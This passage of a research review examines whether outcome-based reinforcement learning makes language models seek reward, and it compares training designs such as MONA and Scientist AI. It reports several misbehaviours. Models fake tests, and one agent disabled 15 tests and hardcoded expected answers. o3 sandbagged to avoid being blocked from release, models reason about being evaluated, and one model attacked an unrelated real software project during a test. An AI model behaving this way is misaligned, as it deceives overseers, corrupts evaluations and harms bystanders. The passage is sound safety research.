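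These results are good evidence of a goal about the score, or of something that functions like one on coding tasks. They don't show whether the model wants the score for its own sake, because a schemer, which seeks reward in training to protect some other goal, would give the same results. The results come from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to rework their documents many times before the method was reliable. They warn that if a new model showed no effect, it would be hard to tell whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or the documents hadn't worked.

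*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first attempt to repeat the experiment elsewhere. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after outcome training, and the effect did not replicate. This was a course project on a different model, so it hardly undermines the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that any amount of outcome training on any model produces reward-seeking.

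### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The argument that outcome training produces consequentialists relies partly on the claim that varied tasks favour general methods. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, expresses this claim mathematically. It describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

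A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model solves a task in the ordinary way in 98% of attempts, uses a trick that works only on that kind of task in 1%, and reasons about what the grader will reward in the other 1%. The trick improves the score by 0.5, and reasoning about the grader improves it by 0.2. Each unit of training multiplies an approach's weight by $e$ raised to the power of that improvement.

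With 40 units of training on one kind of task, the trick's weight grows by a factor of $e^{20}$ and it takes over completely. If the same 40 units are spread over 20 kinds of task, each with its own trick, every trick gets only two units and grows by a factor of 2.7. Thinking about the grader helps in all 20, so it grows by $e^{8}$, or about 2,981, and ends up in 97% of attempts. This generously assumes that a habit learned on one task carries over fully to the rest. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, sufficiently varied training also lets reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out rarer.

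A trait doesn't have to improve the score in order to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows internal features of a model through outcome training on grade-school maths problems, a setting close to System A's. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. If $m$ is the strength of a trait in an attempt and $w$ is the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability, the average trait changes by

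$$\Delta \bar m = \mathrm{Cov}(w, m) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta m]$$

The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if it tends to occur in attempts that score well. The second is transmission, which covers changes in how strongly the trait appears in the same attempt after the update.

Suppose a particular phrase appears in 10% of attempts, and attempts with it are correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If an update makes correct attempts 5% more likely, the phrase's share rises to about 10.04%. If nothing else changed, 200 such updates would bring it to roughly 23%, even if the phrase did nothing to improve the answers and only tended to appear alongside a good method.

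In the experiment, the sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, although the size and course of the change differed between features. The Price equation accounted for the changes accurately. The model's answers kept improving after the features had levelled off. These results show that a habit such as mentioning the grader could spread without the model wanting anything from it, but they don't show that the model acquired a goal. Explicit talk about graders is therefore weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behaviour when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

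### Reasoning about graders and tests

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the reasoning that o3 wrote out during the same capabilities-focused training. Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention.

On alignment tests, the model reasoned that it might be in such a test in 20.6% of attempts, up from 2%, although the training included no alignment tasks. It never did so on ability tests, but its reasoning about grading and oversight more broadly increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because the increase also occurred on a task where reasoning length hardly changed. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

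One comparison suggests an interest in something other than the score. Researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that a result above some threshold would stop its developers from releasing it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased a great deal over the course of training. It did not when they said that a result below the threshold would prevent release. The released version of o3 underperformed on purpose, or misbehaved in a similar way, in 10.8% of attempts at the first version of this task, compared with 1.7% for the late checkpoint. OpenAI thinks the consequences for release or for the model's abilities were at least part of the motive. This is some evidence for the kind of fitness-seeker that aims to stay in use, but the prompt itself introduced the idea of being blocked, and the model might have been acting as an AI character in a story would.

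Other findings are less alarming. Successful reward hacking stayed very low during training, so in Meinke's terms the model was seeking reward without much hacking. It also never took on a malicious character, although its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high on many of the alignment tests.

Safety training had uneven effects. On a coding task that is impossible to complete, the share of attempts with reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released model. On the task with the regulator's figures, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest on that task, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. The behaviour is rare in ordinary use, as OpenAI found confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and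 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

Models can also represent graders internally without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, with no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's text. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

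Critics of the concept ask how a model could avoid metagaming. A person who sets a task may or may not want the model to think about what a good result looks like, including how someone will mark it. The model has only the text to go on, so it has to think about matters outside the task to work out what the person wants. Defenders point to clearer cases, such as a model that decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, when the task mentions no monitor. The objection is a good reason to be careful with counts of metagaming, especially as OpenAI doesn't regard metagaming as harmful in itself. It has much less force against the experiment with swapped beliefs, which measures what the model does.

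### Whether reward hacking spreads

If the persona account is right, rewarding a model for cheating on tests should also lead to misconduct unrelated to tests. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it did. They gave a model documents about possible cheats, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, where it learned to cheat. The model went on to cooperate with malicious people, sabotage work and pretend to share its developers' aims.

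Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misconduct, and so did varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, also worked. Its success fits the persona account well, because cheating with permission, like writing insecure code on request, is not evidence of bad character.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result in 2026 with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct varied greatly between runs that should have been alike. It appeared mainly in tests of whether a model would disable a monitor or frame a colleague. In July 2026 another team used reinforcement learning alone, without telling the models about any cheats beforehand, and found almost no wider misconduct.

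| Setup | Models | Documents about cheats first | Training tasks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude | Yes | Coding environments from real training | Strong and consistent |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, several sizes | Yes | Competition programming with three cheats | Inconsistent, with average scores of 4–12% in the best cases |
| Reinforcement learning alone, July 2026 | Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | No | Many coding environments that needed different cheats | Close to zero |

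The July models cheated extensively. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models tried to hack much more often than before in environments they hadn't trained on. But they scored about zero on the six misconduct tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The team then tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding a prompt that called cheating evil and absolutely forbade it. Reward fell while the model obeyed and recovered when it went back to cheating, but its scores for wider misconduct didn't change.

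The documents are the most obvious difference between the setups. They may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a certain kind of character, so that learning one cheat also brings out the character's other traits. But the British reproduction used documents too, so they can't be sufficient.

The variety of cheats could also matter. In the British experiment the same few cheats always worked, and a model trained that way might learn "I am a cheat". A model that needs a different cheat in each environment may learn only the specific methods. The July team considers this explanation partly post hoc, and doubts that its environments were more varied than Anthropic's.

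The choice of models alone doesn't explain the difference, because Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples. Such fine-tuning trains a model on text it might never have written, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. A model with a fairly decent character may therefore learn to cheat without losing that character. Earlier safety training may also have weakened the models' association between cheating and malice. People in the field say that several other attempts to produce wider misconduct through reinforcement learning failed and were never published, so the published results probably overstate how often it happens.

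The July team's best guess is that its models learned a set of cheats and a mild preference for using them. That is much closer to a mixture of narrow motives than to a drive for reward. A model that wanted reward should have done better wherever reward was available, but the gains were uneven. In a maze task, for example, the models could have exploited the program that scored them, and they did so the few times they found it, but they rarely searched the files for it.

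This is in tension with the results from Redwood Research's cheating models, which became far more sensitive to the grader's preferences. The two findings are compatible if such training makes a model follow the grader's preferences when it already knows them, but doesn't make it seek them out. The July result also counts a little against the prediction that variety favours reward-seeking. The test was weak, because almost all of the environments involved software, and the team thinks longer or better-tuned training might have produced a different result.

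### What pretraining text contributes

Some apparent effects of outcome training may come from the text a model was trained on. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on invented documents. One set described a world in which Claude often games its reward, and the other described one in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour.

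The models then did tasks that tempted them to please a scorer at the user's expense, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One of the middle-sized models showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. Rigging a program's tests, a much more blatant cheat, remained very rare. After a little training in answer format, Haiku attempted it in 0.09% of cases with the first set of documents and in 0.02% without any.

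None of this involved a reward for cheating, so a description of what Claude is like was enough to change what Claude did, as the persona account predicts. The result bears on goals that belong to a character. It also shows why Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of their own documents.

Both sets of documents also made the largest model reason about reward more often. Such reasoning rose from 0.5% of responses to 7.3% with the first set and to 2.2% with the second, which described following the user's intentions as the best way to earn reward. Text meant to encourage good behaviour can therefore introduce the idea of reward as a motive.

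More realistic training afterwards removed the worst effects, including the test rigging, and left only small ones. But a further experiment took models that had been trained on the first set of documents and then given ordinary training, after which they reasoned very little about reward. When these models were put in an environment that rewarded cheating, they sought reward substantially more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Pretraining text may therefore leave a tendency that hardly shows until outcome training strengthens it. System C's chance of portraying a corner-cutter could be such a tendency.

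Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They used 92 to 150 million tokens of documents on a single theme, far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining, and the documents made the models somewhat less capable. But pretraining text now includes a lot of discussion of models that cheat, so the direction of the effect matters even if its size in practice is unknown.

### How released models behave

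Released models have been through pretraining, outcome training and safety training, and outsiders rarely know how much of each. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many of these models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

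The three strongest of these models cheated least, so outcome training evidently doesn't make high rates of cheating unavoidable. Their developers may have trained them not to cheat, or closed the loopholes in their training environments. A reward-seeker that expected graders to punish cheating would also cheat rarely, so the low rates can't show which kind of goal a model has. Rates also depend on the test. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate it had detected in any public model on its usual agent software.

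During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project unrelated to the exercise. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no resulting harm, and it replayed the scenario with changes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

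In Anthropic's own incidents, the instructions had described the exercise as a simulation, so a mistaken belief could explain part of the behaviour. The replay makes that explanation less convincing for this case, because the model had the relevant knowledge and it didn't affect what the model did. One would expect this of a system whose goal is a state of the world where its assigned task is finished and harm to bystanders counts for little. But the goal came from the task, so the result doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they remarked more often that they were in a test, so it's unclear whether they would behave as well if they thought they weren't.

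### Graded episodes and ordinary use

Some daily users of these models object that the experiments give a misleading picture of them. If GPT-5.6 Sol treated every request the way it treated METR's tasks, it would be nearly useless, because it would spend its time looking for an answer key that doesn't exist. In practice it discusses software design sensibly and writes code that works, which any theory that predicts cheating everywhere would have to explain.

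The objectors' explanation is that a model learns to behave differently when a request looks like a graded episode. A task with a precise goal, a sealed environment and an automatic score resembles reinforcement learning, unlike a programmer's rambling question about an unfinished project. Models can probably tell the two apart most of the time. On this view, the skills from outcome training carry over to ordinary use much better than the ruthlessness, a difference nobody had good reason to expect.

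The objectors also distinguish flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes. A model that pursues reward changes its methods when circumstances change, whereas a reflex persists regardless and can't plan a way around an obstacle. For example, a model may keep using stock phrases after it has agreed that the user dislikes them. The objectors argue that most of the annoying behaviour in ordinary use is reflexive, and so is weak evidence about goals.

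The researchers who ran the o3 experiments reply that cheating in everyday coding is common enough for many users to notice it, and that one person's good experience is a poor sample. They also point out that o3 adapted to whatever it believed the grader wanted, which a reflex wouldn't do. The objectors accept that finding. The two sides still disagree about how much of the behaviour appears outside graded settings, and whether it is the same behaviour there.

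The good behaviour in ordinary use has other explanations. Developers probably also train on realistic conversations, with graders that judge many qualities at once and are harder to predict or fool. Supervision may also matter, since most ordinary use involves short exchanges with a person who corrects mistakes, whereas graded episodes are long and unattended. People who leave agents alone for hours on difficult projects report more cheating. One describes asking an agent to continue until a few hundred tests passed, and returning to find that it had disabled 15 of them and written the expected answers to ten others into the program.

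An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score, and with and without a person checking in. One user informally tried the first comparison and found that the model raised a visible score in worthless ways, but did much better work when the same criteria appeared only as a description of what the user wanted. Nobody seems to have run this comparison systematically. The answer matters a great deal for System C because its customers increasingly give it a goal, a set of tests and permission to continue until the tests pass, so an ordinary job closely resembles a training episode.

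## Training methods that try to keep a premise

Developers worried about what a model learns from being trained on outcomes can change what training rewards. Several designs do this while still aiming for strong reasoning. Each protects a particular premise, but each has a drawback, usually that the model is less capable or takes more work to supervise.

### Approval for each step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", protects the premise of bounded tasks by shortening the credit bound to a single step. A step is whatever the model does before its environment responds, such as one of System C's commands. Training gives C no credit for anything that happens after the command, so it never rewards C for using an early command to set up a later trick.

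Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the model goes on to collect from there. MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

$$r(s,a) + A(s,a)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. $V$ and $A$ both concern the future, but $V$ depends on what actually happens, including the success of tricks that nobody foresaw. $A$ depends only on what the overseer expects.

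The developers let the model attempt the whole task and then cut the transcript into steps. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, scores each step without seeing its results. The usual update rule then treats every step as a complete episode. If C runs a hundred commands, the weight the update gives to the tokens of the third command depends only on that command's score, whereas in ordinary training it would depend on whether the tests passed at the end.

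Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a task much like C's. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program and was scored on the fraction of its own tests that the program passed. The test ratings counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

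Suppose the rater gives both careful and trivial tests the full score of 0.1, and the program passes 70% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ for careful tests and $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ for trivial ones, so trivial tests become more common. MONA credits the step with 0.1 in both cases.

The results largely matched this arithmetic. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on held-out tests, but it scored lower in training, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have preferred the model that cheated. Both models had the same raters and scoring, so the improvement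 came only from how credit was assigned.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a score of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. With ordinary training, the model scored higher by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and it almost never set off the monitor. With MONA, its score stayed at about 0.4. In a bidding game between two agents, ordinary training did not produce the collusion the researchers expected, so the game could not test whether MONA prevents it.

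The clearest numbers come from a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera detects the box going in and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can push both in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its results for ordinary training and for MONA from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and adds a version in which the overseer is a trained classifier.

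| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect overseer scored each move by calculating how well an ideal player would do afterwards, which no overseer of a real task can do. Heath's overseer learned from examples, and the agent it supervised mostly failed. Heath's runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so longer training might help. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

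### Steering the overseer

A model trained with MONA can still gain by influencing its overseer. In a causal diagram, MONA removes every path from an action to the score that runs through later situations, but it leaves the path through the overseer's opinion of the present action. C could learn to add confident comments that make a bad command look sensible. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints their answers. If C puts a hundred actions into one script, they count as one step, so developers have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

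An overseer that judges whole trajectories is easier for the model to influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested one on the loan task. It gave the model's summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and approved the summary if the decision was right. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the answer that matched the applicant's nationality. Nobody had approved of using nationality, but using it made the copy's decision more likely to be right, and approval depended on that. Even a prediction market could cause this problem. Traders might notice the hidden clue, expect a high score and push up the summary's rating, and the developers would never learn why. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and scores every step by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

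MONA also changes only the update rule, so developers reintroduce selection for outcomes if they keep whichever version of the model has the best final results. Population-based training did the same in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

MONA's main drawback is that it limits how far a model's abilities can go beyond what its overseer understands. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, experts took it for a mistake, and an overseer judging the move in advance would have discouraged it. A model trained with MONA can still do better than one that imitates an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer scores each step by how well an expert would do from there, perfect training produces a model at least as good as the expert. Suppose an expert picks at random between two moves, winning 60% of the time after one and 50% after the other.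 A perfect imitator wins 55% of the time, while a model trained with MONA always picks the better move and wins 60%. Because MONA limits ability, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They suggested better monitoring for those systems, and MONA once people can no longer rely on detecting the cheats.

### Scoring the lines of a solution

System A takes only one step in MONA's sense, because nothing responds to it until it gives its answer. Its developers could still have an overseer mark each line of its reasoning, which researchers call process supervision. This catches solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning, which A's ordinary score can't detect.

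Scoring each line of a solution doesn't by itself stop a line from getting credit for the lines after it. Suppose the third line of a 20-line solution makes a false claim that simplifies the rest. It scores 0 and each of the 17 lines after it scores 1, for a total of 17 from the third line on. An honest third line scores 1, but the harder work after it averages 0.7 a line, for a total of 12.9. Training favours the false claim if it adds up these scores, and the honest line if it credits each line only with its own score. The MONA experiments support this, since models in ordinary training also had a score for each step and still learned to cheat.

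The source of the marks matters too. An automatic method is to have the model continue from a given line many times and mark the line by how often it reaches the right answer. This measures how useful the line is, but it is still outcome-based training, with credit given to each line instead of the whole answer. Marks based on a person's judgement would keep A's reasoning within what that person finds convincing, which restores a little of the imitation ceiling. But this would take a great deal of marking and rule out unfamiliar methods that work. The benefit may not justify these drawbacks for A, because A can influence only its own text.

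### A predictor trained to explain a fixed record

Scientist AI is meant to protect the no-goal premise. In the July 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a program first rewrites the training data as statements that are either true or false. It enters measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, whether or not the Earth is doing so. A diary entry by someone who is afraid of dying becomes evidence about that person. A base model would instead have to write the diary's next line, and could pick up the fear along with the style.

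The Scientist AI predictor has to account for these records, and one possible explanation of a claim is that it is true. Suppose sellers write most of the web pages about a remedy, so 80% of pages would praise it if it worked and 75% would praise it if it didn't. A base model completing such a page would praise the remedy at least 75% of the time. For the Scientist AI predictor, a page of praise is only 1.07 times as likely if the remedy works, so one such page would raise the probability that it works from an initial 10% to 10.6%.

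The training objective is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the data and some starting assumptions. The posterior can be wrong if the data are misleading, but it doesn't depend on what anyone will do with the predictor's answers.

Training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that neither the updates nor the choice of checkpoint depends on what deployed predictions cause. Bengio and colleagues express part of this requirement as a symmetry, in which swapping two futures that are equally likely beforehand should not change how training treats a predictor. In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance that it goes up, between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 75% whenever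 it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Swapping up and down turns this predictor into one that steers towards −5, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't do either. A predictor that always steered the number back to zero would still pass, because the swap leaves it unchanged. The symmetry therefore removes preferences between matching futures but doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

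### The bound on dangerous predictors

Real training never reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They put a guardrail around the predictor, which withholds an answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it raises the odds of that harm by more than a limit the designers have set, compared with never answering. Their theorem states that, at every point in training,

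$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

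The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. Training multiplies that fraction by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so afterward it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, and therefore on average across bands. The theorem assumes that a suitable $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are both small.

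The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and it would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause the harm. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. But the fraction is that small almost entirely because of independence, and a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that has learned to treat flattery as harmless could misjudge every flattering message for the same reason. If one such error produced all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful predictors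 might not be rare if harmful errors lay in directions where predictors with the same loss vary easily.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training depends on what predictions cause, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, perhaps because they share some feature with accurate ones. This argument is plausible for harms that require a plan. But nobody can calculate either number in practice. A search could disprove the assumptions by finding many dangerous predictors, though it couldn't confirm them. Even sampling the relevant predictors is hard, since almost no untrained network predicts well and $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to cover the few that do.

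Even with a perfect predictor, a guardrail can also let small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of a disaster by up to 0.01, and the disaster starts with a probability of one in a million. After 1,000 answers the log-odds could have risen by 10, bringing the probability to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the ideal predictor would stay within the designers' limit over a whole deployment. Designers would have to check this assumption for each use.

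Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they list what the program that rewrites the data has to achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. They also say their safety argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to too little data, or agentic scaffolds, which are programs that call the predictor and act on what it returns. This last gap is large because most uses beyond answering questions need a scaffold. The design also doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so a developer would give up the base model that Systems A, B and C all build on, though Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model as an experiment.

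### Whether such a predictor could compete

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, objects that science depends on actively looking for information, so a system that can't act will always be behind those that can. It also objects on theoretical grounds that observation alone often can't show what causes what. For example, if people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. Giving the vitamin to people chosen at random would settle the question, but a system that can't act couldn't do that.

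One reader replied that people usually describe causes correctly, so a model can learn a great deal about causes from what they write. The response in the same discussion was that this would make the system an index of human knowledge and not a scientist. Bengio and colleagues give a better answer. They point out that the program around the predictor can act, by searching or running a simulation, and give the predictor the results as evidence. The record of a randomised trial is informative about causes no matter who ran the trial, so the theoretical objection doesn't show that a predictor can't learn about causes.

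The practical objection is harder to dismiss, because something has to choose which experiment to run, and outcome training is a good way to improve at choosing. Bengio and colleagues would let a learned component choose if its training rewards better predictions and not effects in the world. This seems workable, but their paper is entirely theoretical, so there is no evidence yet that such a system could keep up with an agent trained on outcomes.

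The post also expresses doubt that anyone can build a formal language that describes reality. The 2026 design avoids that problem by using ordinary sentences, although the unfinished rewriting program faces much of the same difficulty. Another worry is that an answer to how to cure cancer might include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such an answer, but it relies on the same predictor to recognise the danger.

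Competitiveness matters less if the predictor only checks other systems. According to interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Yoshua Bengio's near-term goal for Scientist AI is to use it as a guardrail. A guardrail has to judge an agent's proposals rather than do the agent's work, but judging them gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than the predictor.

### Forecasters trained on past events

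System B protects part of the no-goal premise much more easily, since it starts from an ordinary base model and needs no new way of recording data. It is trained on outcomes, but these are past events that its forecasts can't affect, so it can still meet Bengio and colleagues' condition. However, it loses myopia within its own reasoning and keeps whatever characters the base model learned.

Forecasters trained like System B already work fairly well. The model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* learned from more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket questions. With an improved training method, it was more accurate and better calibrated than the leading reasoning models of early 2025, and its forecasts could have earned a meaningful profit in betting markets. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the early gains from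 training on outcomes at 5–10% of the Brier score (System B's score without the minus sign), so a forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to between 0.18 and 0.19.

Some of that gain could come simply from seeing more questions. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a control for this. The researchers had a model write pairs of forecasts with reasons, ranked each pair by which forecast was closer to the actual outcome, and fine-tuned the model on the rankings. They also trained control models on random rankings, so any advantage over the controls would have to come from the outcomes.

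Outcome training doesn't automatically produce honest probabilities, even with a score that rewards them. In the Polymarket study, the standard method, GRPO, could make models extremely overconfident or make them write gibberish. Unlike the basic update rule, GRPO divides each attempt's weight by the spread of scores among attempts at the same question. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model's two attempts forecast 80% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores 0.04 better, and if it doesn't, it scores 0.36 worse. On average, the 100% forecast scores 0.04 worse ($0.2 \times 0.36 - 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.04$), so the basic rule favours the honest forecast. After the division, the better attempt always gets a weight of 1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their scores. The 100% forecast scores better 80% of the time, so GRPO favours it.

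Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *AlphaBet* that this division makes a forecaster's probabilities worse but hardly changes how often its most likely outcome is correct, so a developer who measured only the share of correct picks would miss the problem. Their own forecaster also learns to search for evidence. It forecasts on several dates before each result and receives a separate score for each forecast. Training on several dates improved both its searches and its probabilities.

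A newer base model may have read the results of past questions during pretraining, so developers have a reason to move to live questions, where a published forecast can affect the event. *FutureWorld* mentions a 2026 system from UniPat AI that trains on new questions every day but scores the forecaster's process against a rubric instead of scoring the result. *FutureWorld* treats this as a weakness because a rubric is only an indirect guide to accuracy. But the rubric helps protect the no-goal premise for the same reason that MONA's approval does, since a score that ignores the result can't reward a forecast for making itself come true. The forecaster also learns nothing from having been wrong.
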